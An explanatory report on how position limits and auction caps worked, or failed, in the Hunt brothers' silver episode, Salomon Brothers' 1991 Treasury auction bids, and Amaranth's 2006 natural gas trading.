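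A fraud in 1963 exposed another weakness in the 1936 Act. Anthony DeAngelis had financed enormous futures positions with warehouse receipts for soybean oil that didn't exist, and 16 firms went bankrupt when the scheme collapsed. The Act prohibited trades that took someone over a limit, but it was unclear whether officials could act against the position itself until Congress settled the question in 1968.

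Grain and soybean prices reached record highs in 1973, and some people again blamed speculators. In 1974 Congress moved futures regulation from the Department of Agriculture to a new agency, the CFTC, and gave it authority over futures in every commodity, including metals. Congress also repealed the 1936 definition of hedging and let the CFTC write its own. Berkovitz (2010) notes in *Background on Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption* that the exchanges' own livestock limits became a precedent for letting them set other limits.

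The CFTC kept the speculative limits it had inherited on farm commodities. The existing copper, silver and gold contracts had no such limits when it licensed them. It first required exchanges to set limits wherever it had set none itself in 1981.

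## What did the Hunt brothers' silver positions show?

Silver futures had no position limits in the summer of 1979, when members of the Hunt family, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, began adding to their already huge silver holdings. The price rose from about $9 an ounce at the end of July to almost $50 in January 1980, then fell to $10.80 on 27 March. The exchanges set limits only after the Hunts had built most of their position.

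The CFTC could have acted earlier. According to its own history, the Senate agriculture committee told the new agency in 1974 to regulate silver futures effectively from its first day. An advisory committee that met in 1976 wanted to replace position limits with better monitoring. In 1977 the agency's economists disagreed and recommended limits in markets where a large speculator could have undue influence, but the agency still set none for silver.

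### Half metal, half futures

According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980*, a 1982 staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bunker and Herbert Hunt started buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it was underpriced. By 31 July 1979 they controlled about 123 million ounces. Most of the later growth came through International Metals Investment Company (IMIC), a new Bermuda company. Trusts for the brothers' children held half of its votes, and two Saudi investors held the rest. By 1 January 1980 the brothers and IMIC controlled 195 million ounces worth nearly $7 billion, about half of it in futures.

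Those futures came to roughly 20,000 contracts of 5,000 ounces each. They made up only 9 percent of the combined open interest on COMEX in New York and the Chicago Board of Trade, but equalled 76 percent of the silver that the two exchanges had certified for delivery. Today's federal formula for farm commodities, applied to the same open interest, would have allowed one speculator about 9,300 contracts.

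Customers of the broker ContiCommodity had also bought heavily. The CFTC found that at the end of December, they and the Hunts together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in COMEX's licensed depositories. They also held contracts for March delivery equal to 122 percent of all the silver there. Short sellers therefore owed them more than twice as much metal as everyone else had there. More silver existed elsewhere, but the sellers would have had to buy it and get it to a licensed depository in time.

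Futures also helped pay for the position. At the end of 1979, a trader could control silver worth more than $170,000 with a deposit of $30,000. Brokers pay out gains on futures in cash every day, so each $1 rise in the price brought the Hunts and IMIC about $97 million. By the end of the year, the two brothers had received about $1.4 billion this way.

### What each measure did to people who already held silver

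Most of the prices below come from the SEC report. The early 1979 price is from Pusey's *A Tale of Two Silver Markets* (2019), and the autumn range is from the Silver Institute, an industry body.

| Date | Event | Price per ounce |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1979 | No position limits | About $6 |
| 31 July | The Hunts control 123 million ounces | About $9 |
| October | Chicago sets a limit of 600 contracts | $15 to $25 |
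| 31 December | The Hunts and IMIC control about 195 million ounces | $34.45 |
| 7 January 1980 | COMEX sets limits of 500 contracts near delivery and 2,000 in all months | $38.75 four days later |
| 17 January | Price peaks | $48.70 at the close |
| 21 January | COMEX allows liquidation only | About $44 |
| 22 January | Chicago restricts its nearest contracts | $34.00 |
| 4 February | COMEX doubles margin on the largest positions | $31 to $38.50 |
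| 10 March | Second fall begins | $29.75 |
| 27 March | Brokers sell the Hunts' contracts | $10.80 |

COMEX repeatedly raised margins and pressed the large holders to cut their positions voluntarily before it set any limit, according to the New York federal court's ruling in *Minpeco, SA v. Hunt* (1988). Higher margins do little to restrain a buyer while the price is rising, because he collects money with each rise, but they strain him once it falls. When COMEX raised the deposit from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract in February, a trader with 10,000 contracts subject to the higher rate had to find another $300 million.

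Chicago limited each trader to 600 contracts about three months before New York set any limit, although both exchanges traded the same metal. When COMEX, the New York exchange, set its own limits, it said that several traders seemed to be using futures to acquire bullion and that the supply of deliverable silver had not kept up with demand. Together, the two exchanges' limits allowed one trader to hold 2,600 contracts. The price still kept rising for another ten days.

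COMEX also had to decide who counted as one trader. On 23 January it told brokers to add together the accounts of Bunker, Herbert and Lamar Hunt, Herbert's son Douglas, and IMIC. Together the five could hold 2,000 contracts on COMEX, instead of the 10,000 they could have held if counted separately.

The liquidation-only rule of 21 January went much further than a limit, because it stopped anyone from opening a new position. Holders could still wait for delivery or close their contracts, but they could sell only to short sellers who wanted to get out. The price fell by about $10 the next day. Chicago applied a similar rule to its January, February and March contracts and ordered traders to reduce February positions by a quarter in each of the next four weeks.

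The Hunts swapped futures for metal instead of selling. In mid-January they agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces of silver for $1.04 billion from Philipp Brothers (Phibro), the trading arm of the metals company Engelhard. In exchange they handed over 5,698 futures contracts, which covered almost exactly the same amount of silver. Their futures position shrank, but they were just as exposed to the silver price and now had to pay in full, including $434 million on 31 March. They took delivery when their other contracts expired, which at $35 an ounce cost $175,000 a contract.

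To pay for all this, the family and its companies increased their silver loans from $522 million on 17 January to $1.42 billion by 27 March. Some banks refused to lend. Barclays worried, among other things, that if it had to sell so much silver, the price would fall too low for the bank to recover the loan.

The second fall in price began almost seven weeks after the liquidation-only rule, so that rule can't be its only cause. High prices had cut industrial demand and led people to sell silver they had been keeping. The Hunts had been buying much of the metal on offer, and they were running out of cash.

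### How close the brokers came to failing

The Hunts traded through about twenty firms, none of which knew how much silver the family held at the others. On 13 March IMIC told the broker Merrill Lynch that it couldn't pay a margin call on time. Four days later the brothers told another broker, Bache, that they had no cash for a $44 million call. Both firms accepted silver instead, though its price was falling. By 26 March the Hunts had stopped paying altogether, but their brokers still had to pay the exchanges' clearinghouses every day.

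A daily price limit hid the size of the Hunts' losses. Contracts for later months could fall by only $1 a day, while the price for immediate delivery fell freely. By 27 March the gap between the two prices was more than $13 an ounce. Brokers customarily valued accounts at the later-month prices, even though nobody would trade at them. On that basis the Hunt accounts at Bache's parent group were worth $122 million more than they owed, but at prices where someone would buy, they were worth $120 million less. Bache's brokerage arm had only $52 million of capital above the legal minimum.

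COMEX then loosened its rules. On 26 March, after a request from Bache, it cut silver margins by a third, which freed about $80 million for the firm. Bache also asked COMEX not to open silver trading the next morning. When COMEX decided to open as usual, Merrill Lynch began to sell, according to the SEC.

The CFTC's chairman testified that the outcome was a "close thing", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The silver 'meltdown' that wasn't*. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that officials had considered acting in the silver market but decided against it, and that the Fed had no authority over commodity markets or brokers. The Hunts eventually repaid the brokers, helped by a $1.1 billion bank loan through the family's oil company. They settled with Engelhard by giving up silver and a share of their Arctic oil licences.

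The SEC staff drew a different lesson than the CFTC did. They proposed capping how much a broker could lose to one customer or group of related customers, and restoring the extra capital charges for concentrated commodity positions that SEC rules had included until 1979. These measures would have dealt with forced liquidation more directly than a position limit, because they would also have covered loans against bullion.

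### Did the Hunts manipulate the price?

In August 1988, a civil jury found that the three Hunt brothers had conspired with IMIC and an associate, Mahmoud Fustok, to manipulate silver prices. The trial judge, Morris Lasker, recorded that all five were found liable under the Commodity Exchange Act, antitrust law and New York fraud law, and that all except Lamar Hunt were also found liable for racketeering. The jury awarded more than $130 million to the plaintiff, Minpeco, a silver company owned by the Peruvian government, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), which added that the CFTC was about to resume its own manipulation case. The verdict did not establish how much of silver's rise from $9 to almost $50 the conspirators caused.

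In testimony reprinted in The New American as *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt told Congress that he had bought mostly before July 1979, at around $8.50, because he feared inflation. That may be true of his own accounts, but it leaves out the futures on about 50 million ounces that IMIC, where he was an officer, bought in August and September. His point about inflation is stronger, since other people were buying for the same reason. The Silver Institute also describes a worldwide rush into silver at the time, though it represents an industry that would rather credit investors than a conspiracy for the price rise.

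Jeffrey Williams, a Stanford economist who testified for the defence, interviewed the judge, jurors, lawyers and other experts for his book on the case, *Manipulation on Trial*. He argues that manipulation is hard to define in a sophisticated market and questions how experts at the trial read the statistics, calculated damages and inferred intent. In a review, Webb (1996) writes that Williams distinguishes four kinds of manipulation, one of which is a corner or squeeze, and doubts that a jury of economists who believe in efficient markets would have reached the same verdict. Kleit (2018), in *Some Historical Manipulation Cases*, argues that the Hunts did not manipulate silver.

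These objections apply more to the general price rise than to the Hunts' power over short sellers. Phibro had sold about 12,000 contracts to hedge its silver inventory, and when it wanted to reduce that position, it concluded that only the Hunts held enough contracts to make a deal. There is also some sign that the large buyers cooperated. Naji Nahas, a ContiCommodity customer, lent the Hunts $29.5 million between mid-January and late March, though a loan made after the peak doesn't prove that he and the Hunts had coordinated their buying before it.

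There is strong evidence that the Hunts and their associates could have squeezed short sellers in March, but much weaker evidence that they caused most of the rise in silver prices. The largest known claims were for March delivery, and the exchanges changed the rules in January. This makes silver a less clear test than the soybean squeeze of 1989, where the distortion vanished when the contract expired.

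### Did the exchanges change the rules to help themselves?

The Hunts and others alleged that exchange board members had acted out of self-interest. Some board members or their employers were short silver and faced large margin calls each time the price rose. Two COMEX board members abstained from the vote on position limits. Ten voted for the liquidation-only rule and five abstained.

Phibro's position shows what a metal dealer had at stake. It had sold 12,000 contracts against its stocks, so a $1 rise in the price cost it $60 million in cash, while the matching gain was tied up in unsold metal. It feared it might have to find another $3 billion. A lower price would have ended the drain on its cash, though it would not have made a fully hedged dealer richer. After the deal with the Hunts, however, Phibro also needed them to stay solvent, because they owed it hundreds of millions of dollars.

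Several investors sued. The plaintiff in *Bishop v. Commodity Exchange, Inc* (1983) claimed that COMEX's board had passed the liquidation-only rule for its members' own financial benefit. The defendants included COMEX, Phibro, a senior Phibro executive and other metal dealers. Lasker refused to dismiss the case in 1984. In *Gordon v. Hunt*, the court also found allegations of bad faith against the exchanges adequate. Neither decision established that the allegations were true. The emergency rules also affected people with no link to the Hunts, and the plaintiff in *Grosser v. Commodity Exchange, Inc* (1986) sued on behalf of everyone who had held a long silver position between 8 January and 27 March.

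In February 1982 the CFTC's chairman told Congress that its review had "failed to uncover evidence that would prove conflicts of interest". The SEC notes that the exchanges had consulted the CFTC on their measures, and Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*, an account of the CFTC's 1985 complaint, reports that COMEX acted under pressure from the CFTC. Because the CFTC had no financial stake in silver, its involvement weakens the charge that the rules served only the board. But some of the people who voted did have money at stake, so even an honest vote was bound to look suspect.

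### A cap in advance and the rule of 1981

In Senate Agriculture Committee hearings published as *Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market* (1980), ContiCommodity's chairman, Walter Goldschmidt, said that limits would have helped if the exchanges had imposed them by September 1979. He objected to applying them to existing positions because he considered that equivalent to forced liquidation. His firm's customers were among the large holders, so he had an interest in making this argument, but traders already above a new limit would have to close out the excess to comply.

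If a limit of 2,600 contracts had applied from the start, the Hunts would have had to stop at 13 million ounces. A fall from the year-end price to $10.80 would then have cost them about $307 million on their futures, compared with nearly $2.4 billion on 20,000 contracts. Applying the limit to their existing position left them 17,400 contracts over it. Those contracts covered 87 million ounces, more than half of what American industry used in 1979. Someone had to buy them back or deliver the metal, and the liquidation-only rule then shut out new buyers.

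An exchange that sets a cap in advance also doesn't have to choose the limit when everyone knows who will gain from it. Such a cap would not have stopped the Hunts from buying bullion, but they would have had to buy it without most of the cash from their futures gains.

In 1980 the CFTC proposed requiring exchanges to set position limits on every contract without a federal limit, and it adopted the rule in 1981. It thought limits might have prevented the harm from the collapse in silver prices. Critics replied that it had not shown this, and that one episode in silver did not justify limits in markets with ample deliverable supplies. The agency answered that every market has a limited capacity to absorb the building and selling of very large positions. It also cited what Congress had found in 1936, which concerned its legal duty but was not evidence that limits work.

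The rule required exchanges to base their limits on the positions that speculators customarily held. Those positions are easy to measure, but they are a poor guide to how much of the commodity sellers could deliver. In 1982 Congress confirmed that exchanges could set their own limits, as long as these were no higher than any federal limits. Exchanges set limits for gold and copper in 1983 and for platinum and palladium in 1984.

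The CFTC approved the emergency silver limits as lasting rules on 4 April 1980, eight days after the crash. In 1984 it let both exchanges raise them to 1,500 contracts in the spot month and 6,000 in all months combined. The 6,000-contract limit was still less than a third of the Hunts' futures position at the end of 1979. From 1992 the CFTC allowed COMEX to replace the limit outside the spot month with an accountability level.

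## Do caps on bidding protect government bond auctions?

The US Treasury had a cap in 1991 on the share of a government debt auction that one bidder could buy, but the bond dealer Salomon Brothers exceeded it in several auctions by bidding in its customers' names. In the auction that exposed the firm, though, most of the notes that Salomon and its customers won came from genuine bids that the cap allowed.

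### Selling notes before they exist

In a Treasury note auction, a competitive bidder states an amount and the yield (the annual return) it will accept. The Treasury accepts the lowest yields first and works upwards until it has sold all the notes. If bids at the last accepted yield exceed what is left, each of those bidders gets the same fraction of its bid. Small investors can bid noncompetitively by naming only an amount and accepting the yield the auction produces.

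In 1991 each winning competitive bidder paid the price it had bid. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve Board's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) describes a system that still ran on paper. Large dealers kept employees in the lobby of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to take last-minute instructions by telephone and fill in bids by hand. The 38 primary dealers, which trade directly with the Federal Reserve, bought about 72 percent of the notes and bonds sold to private investors, not counting what they bought for customers.

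Trading in a Treasury note starts before its auction. In the "when-issued" market, which lasts almost two weeks, people trade a note that the Treasury has announced but not yet issued. A dealer can sell a pension fund $100 million of notes it doesn't own and plan to buy them at the auction. This helps the Treasury because bidders learn what price to expect and dealers have longer to find buyers.

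However, the dealers then have to obtain the notes. Before every note and bond auction from January 1990 to September 1991, primary dealers as a group had sold more than they had bought. Their net short position averaged nearly 40 percent of what they then won for themselves. Simon (1994) therefore considers the risk of winning too few notes extremely important in these auctions.

A dealer who wins too few notes can buy them later or borrow them through a repurchase agreement, or repo. In a repo, the owner of a note sells it for cash and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, in effect borrowing cash against it. If many short sellers need the same note, they accept a low interest rate on their cash to get it, and traders call the note "special". Its owner gains from the shortage by selling the note at a higher price or by borrowing cash at the low rate.

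Suppose the Treasury sells $10 billion of notes and dealers still need $4 billion of them to deliver what they have promised. If one bidder owns $8.7 billion, the dealers can get at most $1.3 billion elsewhere and must get at least $2.7 billion from that bidder. A 35 percent cap would limit the bidder to $3.5 billion, so the dealers could get all they need from the other owners, provided those owners were willing to sell or lend. If half of the other owners' $6.5 billion belongs to investors who will do neither, the dealers must still get at least $750 million from the large bidder.

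### What the 35 percent rule limits

The Treasury has capped awards to a single bidder since 1962 and has set the cap at 35 percent since September 1981. A bidder's net long position counts towards the cap. In 1991 that position included the bidder's purchases minus its sales in the when-issued, futures and forward markets.

In July 1990 the Treasury added a limit on bids, and it now ignores any part of a bidder's demand at a single yield that exceeds 35 percent of the offering. Until then, some dealers had bid for more than the whole issue at the yield they expected to be the last one accepted. If other bidders want $10 billion of a $10 billion issue at that yield, a dealer who bids for $3.5 billion gets about $2.6 billion, its proportional share. Under the old rule, a dealer who bid for $10 billion would have qualified for half the issue, and the award cap would have reduced that to $3.5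 billion. The Treasury changed the rule after Salomon tried this tactic in a sale of bonds by the Resolution Funding Corporation, a federally backed borrower.

Both limits still apply. Bidders calculate their net long position half an hour before the deadline, according to TreasuryDirect. A bidder with a net short position reports zero, according to TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Auction Rules*, so selling notes in advance doesn't raise its cap.

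The Treasury's 35 percent cap limits what a bidder can win at the auction, but the bidder may buy more the next day. A futures position limit, by contrast, applies for as long as the trader holds the contracts. The Treasury also treats each customer of a dealer as a separate bidder with its own cap.

### Bids in other people's names

Salomon admitted in August 1991 to unauthorised bids in five auctions. The details come mainly from the firm's own disclosures.

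| Auction | Salomon's own bid | Unauthorised bids | What Salomon bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 1990, $8.5 billion of four-year notes | $2.975 billion | $1 billion | 24% |
| 7 February 1991, $11 billion of 30-year bonds | $2.331 billion | $1 billion | Less than 35% |
| 21 February, $9 billion of five-year notes | $3.15 billion | Two of $3.15 billion | 57% |
| 25 April, $9 billion of five-year notes | $3 billion | $1 billion of a $2.5 billion customer bid | More than 35% |
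| 22 May, about $12.25 billion of two-year notes | $4.2 billion | $500 million of a $2 billion customer bid | 38% |

In December, Salomon broke only the limit on bids. It blamed the first February bid on a practical joke that went wrong when a clerk misread a crossed-out order. After the auctions, it moved the notes into its own account and suppressed the confirmations its customers should have received.

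On 21 February Salomon entered three maximum bids, one for itself and two in customers' names, for a total of 105 percent of the issue. All three were at the highest accepted yield, where each bidder got 54 percent of its bid, so Salomon received 57 percent of the notes.

One of the false bids was in the name of Warburg Asset Management. S.G. Warburg, an affiliated dealer, had bid for itself at the same yield, and New York Fed staff noticed the connection within minutes. Salomon told them that the customer was really Mercury Asset Management, another member of the Warburg group. Officials discussed only whether the dealer and the customer counted as one bidder. They accepted both bids because their combined awards came to less than 35 percent.

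On 17 April the Treasury wrote to Mercury that it would treat the two firms as one bidder in future, and sent a copy to Paul Mozer, who ran government bond trading at Salomon. Officials had worked out which companies were related but had not discovered that Mercury never placed the bid. Mozer showed the letter to his superiors, who learned that month that Salomon had bought the notes for itself. They did not promptly tell the government, and Salomon broke the rules again in April and May.

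### The squeeze of May 1991

Before the auction on 22 May, dealers were trading the new two-year note at a yield of about 6.83 percent. Salomon bid 6.81 percent for itself and its customers, and the Treasury filled all of their bids. Together they won $10.6 billion, or 87 percent of the issue. Bidding 0.02 percentage points below the market yield raised the price they paid by only about 0.04 percent, or roughly $4 million. By the time the Treasury issued the notes on 31 May, Salomon and its customers had bought more and raised their share to almost 94 percent.

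Jordan and Jordan (1996), in *SALOMON-BROTHERS AND THE MAY 1991 TREASURY AUCTION*, attribute Salomon's control of at least 86 percent of the issue to improper bidding. Based on the agencies' figures, improper bids appear to account for only a small part of that share. Salomon had failed to report a net long position of $590 million. Reporting it would have cut Salomon's maximum award to about $3.7 billion. It got $4.7 billion, including $500 million it had added to a customer's bid. Without that extra $1 billion, Salomon and its customers would still have won about 78 percent of the issue. One customer had bid for exactly 35 percent on its own.

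The false bids therefore explain how Salomon took 57 percent of the February notes, but not most of the concentration in May. Even a perfect check on bidders' identities would have left Salomon and a few genuine customers with most of the May issue. Salomon had also agreed to finance its customers' positions. That gave Salomon and those customers a common interest in the notes, though it doesn't prove they decided together when to sell or lend.

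The squeeze affected prices. Jegadeesh (1993) found in *Treasury Auction Bids and the Salomon Squeeze* that the notes traded significantly above their estimated competitive price during the four weeks after issue. They were also expensive to borrow. Salomon generally financed its notes at interest rates one to two percentage points below the usual repo rate. At those rates, a dealer who borrowed $1 billion of the notes for four weeks gave up about $0.8 million to $1.6 million in interest.

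Jegadeesh found less support for press claims that collusion generally made Treasury auctions excessively profitable. On average, auction prices were slightly higher than the prices dealers later bid for the same securities in the market. In 17 of 66 note and bond auctions between January 1990 and September 1991, one primary dealer and its customers won at least 35 percent of the issue, but such concentration did not usually lead to a squeeze.

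A squeeze can also develop without concentrated auction awards, and a cap on awards can't prevent that kind. Awards of the two-year notes auctioned in April 1991 were not especially concentrated, but the notes became scarce almost four weeks later. Several large buyers had reportedly bought much of the issue, and owners did not make enough notes available through repos.

Complaints about the May notes led to the investigations that forced Salomon's admissions. On 18 August the Treasury barred the firm from auctions. Later that day, after Salomon's board had acted, the Treasury allowed the firm to bid for itself but not for customers. Some of Salomon's top managers lost their posts. In 1992 the firm agreed to pay $290 million in sanctions, according to the SEC. If a bidder broke only the auction rules, the Treasury could do no more than exclude it, so heavier punishment required proof of fraud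 or another legal violation.

### Checking the customers

The New York Fed began telephoning customers in August 1991 to verify large winning bids. The Treasury and the Fed then required any customer who won more than $500 million to confirm the bid in writing by 10 a.m. the next business day. If the customer did not, the dealer had to pay for the notes itself. If that would take the dealer over the 35 percent limit, the Treasury would sell fewer notes.

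All the false bids in the table would have triggered the rule, though the $510 million December award barely exceeded the threshold. Confirmation would not have revealed Salomon's unreported position in May. The Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve Board acknowledged that the Treasury had no satisfactory way to verify what bidders said about their positions.

Salomon was not the only firm to report false customer orders. In January 1992, 98 dealers and banks settled charges over inaccurate records of customer orders or sales in bonds issued by government-sponsored enterprises such as Fannie Mae. Most of these enterprises seem to have suspected that the reported orders were unreliable, but they couldn't tell which firms were inflating them.

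Other firms evaded the much smaller cap on noncompetitive bids by having a list of employees and customers each bid for the maximum, which was then $1 million. The firms resold the notes straight after the auction. Telephoning the bidders would not expose the scheme, because they all existed and had agreed to bid. To catch it, officials have to find out who controls the money and takes the profit, as futures regulators do under their rules on common control.

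Today a division of a company can qualify for its own bidding cap if it makes its own investment decisions, shares no bidding information with the rest of the company and keeps separate records. It must apply to the Treasury and certify that it meets these conditions.

### Why the Treasury left the cap at 35 percent

The Treasury considered lowering the cap to 25 or 30 percent but worried that this would discourage aggressive bidding. An increase of 0.01 percentage points in its borrowing costs would have cost taxpayers more than $300 million a year. The Treasury also decided not to limit the combined awards of a dealer and its customers, because a dealer planning a large bid would have had to send customers elsewhere. This objection is reasonable, but without such a limit a dealer and its customers could still together obtain most of an issue, as Salomon and its customers had with the May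 notes.

Instead, the Treasury tried to widen the market. From November 1991 any registered government securities dealer could bid for customers, which previously only primary dealers and banks could do. The Treasury also let more bidders take part without a deposit and raised the cap on noncompetitive awards of notes and bonds to $5 million, since increased to $10 million.

The Treasury's strongest new measure was a promise to sell more of any note in an acute and lasting shortage, without first having to prove manipulation. The agencies suggested additional sales of $1 billion to $5 billion. In May 1991, another $5 billion could have raised the amount of notes held by investors other than Salomon and its customers from about $0.7 billion to $5.7 billion. A futures exchange can't relieve a shortage this way because it can't create more of a commodity such as wheat.

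In May 1991 the Treasury rejected the idea of selling more of a note to relieve a squeeze. It feared that investors would pay less at auctions if it might later sell more of the same notes, that losing traders would keep asking for help, and that it would raise cash it didn't need. By 1992 it thought a long squeeze could do more damage. Promising to sell more may also deter squeezes, since anyone who corners a note risks a sudden fall in its price.

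The Treasury, the SEC and the New York Fed wanted backup authority to demand confidential reports from holders of large positions in a particular security, including when-issued positions. They were thinking especially of hedge funds, which were largely unregulated. The Federal Reserve Board disagreed, arguing that extra supply made the reports unnecessary and that some investors might move their business abroad to keep their positions secret. Congress gave the Treasury the authority in 1993. Under the Treasury's rules, holders report only when the Treasury asks about a named security, whereas futures brokers report large positions every day. Reports made on request can help explain a shortage, but they are less useful for spotting one before it appears.

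### One price for every winner

After a trial that began in 1992 with two-year and five-year notes, the Treasury switched all its auctions to a single price in November 1998. Every winner now pays the price that corresponds to the highest accepted yield. Under the old method, a dealer who badly needed the May notes could have bid 6.75 percent to be sure of winning, but would have paid far more than the market price. With a single price, the dealer could have made the same bid and paid the price for 6.81 percent, if that was the highest accepted yield.

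A single price also protects a would-be squeezer from overpaying. The Treasury still keeps bids secret, so short sellers learn that someone has outbid them only after the auction closes. The agencies had favoured an open auction in several rounds, which would have let short sellers see unexpected demand and raise their bids.

*Discriminatory versus Uniform Treasury Auctions* (1996), which studied when-issued trades during the trial, provides some indirect evidence for the single price. Trading was heavier than in auctions where winners paid their own bids, and price volatility fell after the auction instead of rising. This suggests that bidders had better information beforehand and faced less risk of a squeeze. A direct comparison of what bidders paid with when-issued prices gave mixed results.

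## Why did accountability levels not stop Amaranth?

The Treasury kept a fixed cap on auction awards after 1991, but American futures regulators began letting exchanges in their largest markets replace fixed limits with accountability levels. These levels let an exchange question a large trader and order it to reduce its position. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors exceeded its levels in natural gas almost every month. When the exchange finally told it to cut back, Amaranth moved the positions to a competing market that had no limits.

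### How accountability levels replaced fixed limits

In January 1992 the CFTC let the Chicago Mercantile Exchange replace position limits with accountability levels in several foreign currencies and in Eurodollar futures, which track the interest rate on dollar deposits held abroad. It did so because these markets were growing deeper. In the most liquid financial contracts, a trader above the level only had to explain the position if the exchange asked. In slightly less liquid ones, the trader also had to stop adding to the position if the exchange said so.

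In June 1992 the agency offered exchanges the stricter version for certain metals and energy contracts, but only outside the spot month. A 1999 rule turned these exemptions into a general policy. A contract qualified once it had traded for at least 12 months and passed thresholds for open interest and volume, though the spot month still needed a fixed limit.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 went further by replacing many detailed rules with broad "core principles". Core Principle 5 told exchanges to adopt "position limitations or position accountability for speculators, where necessary and appropriate". Congress kept the CFTC's own duty to set limits, so the agency could still have capped natural gas positions itself.

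The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) applied its fixed natural gas limit of 1,000 contracts only in the last three days of trading. Before that, it used an accountability level of 12,000 contracts, both for any single month and for a trader's net position across all months. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened when a trader crossed that level. NYMEX staff compared the position with open interest and checked whether options or swaps offset it. They could then allow the position, raise the level for that trader or order a reduction. Exceeding the level was legal unless the trader disobeyed such an order.

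This flexibility is reasonable because the same position can matter more or less depending on the market. A position of 12,000 contracts is dominant if only 20,000 are outstanding and they are about to expire, but it matters much less if 100,000 are outstanding and expiry is months away. However, the system works only if the exchange is willing to refuse traders who want to hold too much.

### Amaranth's bets on winter gas

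Amaranth began in 2000 with about $600 million and traded mainly convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. As returns from bonds fell, it put more money into energy and hired a natural gas trader, Brian Hunter. In 2005 it bought cheap options that would pay off if gas prices jumped, and prices did jump after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. By 2006 it managed about $8 billion.

Gas usually costs more in winter, when people heat their homes. Amaranth bet that the gap between winter and summer prices would widen. It bought futures for January 2007 and sold futures for November 2006, a combination called a spread. If January gas rises by 50 cents per MMBtu and November gas by 20 cents, the trader gains 30 cents, or $3,000 on each pair of 10,000-MMBtu contracts.

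By the end of February 2006, Amaranth held nearly 60 percent of NYMEX open interest in the January contract and nearly 70 percent in the November contract. The spread between the two contracts rose from $1.40 in mid-February to about $2.20 in late April, and the fund's energy trades gained more than $1 billion in April.

In May Amaranth tried to sell some of its positions but found too few buyers at the prices of the time. It lost $1.16 billion in the last week of the month. One of its traders told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the firm thought it could get out "for maybe a billion dollars" but decided to wait.

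Amaranth then bought more. By the end of July, across both exchanges it used, it was long about 80,000 contracts for January 2007 and 60,000 for March 2007, and short about 60,000 for September 2006 and 80,000 for April 2007. The January position covered almost as much gas as all American households combined used that month.

### What NYMEX did

NYMEX staff reviewed these positions repeatedly. The shares in the table count only futures on NYMEX.

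| Date in 2006 | What staff found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 3,646 short contracts close to expiry, over a special limit of 2,500 | Warning letter |
| 7 April | About 32,000 short May contracts, over a level already raised to 25,000 | Official advises against raising it again |
| 31 May | 3,363 long contracts close to expiry, again over 2,500 | Second warning letter |
| 1 June | Net long position of about 34,000 across all months | Official recommends raising the level to 40,000 |
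| Mid-June | 41 to 79 percent of open interest in five contract months | No reduction ordered |
| 24 July | 22 to 81 percent in six contract months | No reduction ordered |
| 8 August | 45 percent of September | Amaranth told to reduce |
| 10 August | 63 percent of October | Amaranth told to reduce immediately |

On 8 August NYMEX told Amaranth that it was generally comfortable with a trader holding up to about a third of the market. Amaranth cut its September position partly by shifting it into October, so NYMEX had to object to the October position too. By 11 August Amaranth's share of September open interest was down to 29 percent, and NYMEX was satisfied.

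Meanwhile, Amaranth was adding to the same bets on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market. ICE's natural gas swap settled at the final NYMEX price, so for a speculator it was practically the same product. But the 2000 Act had exempted electronic energy markets for large traders from most CFTC oversight. Critics called this the "Enron loophole", after the energy company that had asked for it. ICE had no position limits or accountability levels. Hunter had told another trader in April that "one thing that's nice" about ICE "is there are no expiration limits".

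By 29 August, the last day of trading in the September contract, Amaranth was short about 105,000 September contracts and 90,000 October contracts across both exchanges. Its short position in the September contract had nearly doubled in eight days.

### The last hour of the September contract

That morning NYMEX asked Amaranth to trade in an orderly way and avoid heavy trading in the final half hour, when the settlement price was set. Amaranth stopped trading at about 1:15 p.m., more than an hour before the close. It had been selling September contracts and buying October ones, while another hedge fund, Centaurus, took the other side.

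With Amaranth gone, Centaurus kept buying. The September price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour, and Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day. It complained to NYMEX that someone had pushed up the price artificially. The investigators agreed that large-scale trading, rather than news about gas, seemed to explain the rise, but noted that Amaranth's own large-scale trading also seemed to have moved the price that morning.

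NYMEX's request was sensible in itself, because it kept one very large trader from influencing the settlement price. But it applied to only one of the two dominant traders, so it left the other with much more influence.

The next day Amaranth had to post another $944 million in margin, and by 8 September its total requirement exceeded $3 billion. It no longer had the cash to support the spreads by buying more. The gap between March and April 2007 prices fell from $2.49 on 25 August to $1.15 on 15 September. A trader holding 59,000 pairs of contracts, roughly what Amaranth held at the end of July, would have lost about $790 million.

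Over the following weekend Hunter asked Centaurus to bid for some of the positions. Its head, John Arnold, offered only 45 to 60 cents for the March–April spread and wrote that "the only reason it's still $1 is because of your position". As a potential buyer, Arnold had a reason to talk the price down, but four days later the spread was at 58 cents.

On 20 September Amaranth sold its energy positions to the hedge fund Citadel and to JPMorgan Chase, which had cleared its trades. It also liquidated the rest of its portfolio. Its gas positions had lost more than $2 billion since late August, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

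### Tolerance, blind spots and delay

NYMEX tolerated very large positions partly because it had several ways to measure them. In June Amaranth held 79 percent of NYMEX futures for March 2008, but 39 percent if staff also counted options and swaps. Counting them lowered its share for January 2007 from 52 to 26 percent. It is fair to count offsetting options because they reduce the trader's risk, but the lower percentages also made it easier to leave the position alone. NYMEX had no fixed share at which it had to act.

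The level for all months combined was even less useful, because it let long positions cancel out short ones. On 24 July Amaranth's NYMEX positions for September, October, January, March and April added up to about 206,000 contracts before netting, but its net position was only about 5,000 long, well below the 12,000 level. The net position is a sensible measure of a bet on the general price of gas, but it is almost useless for measuring a bet on the difference between winter and summer prices.

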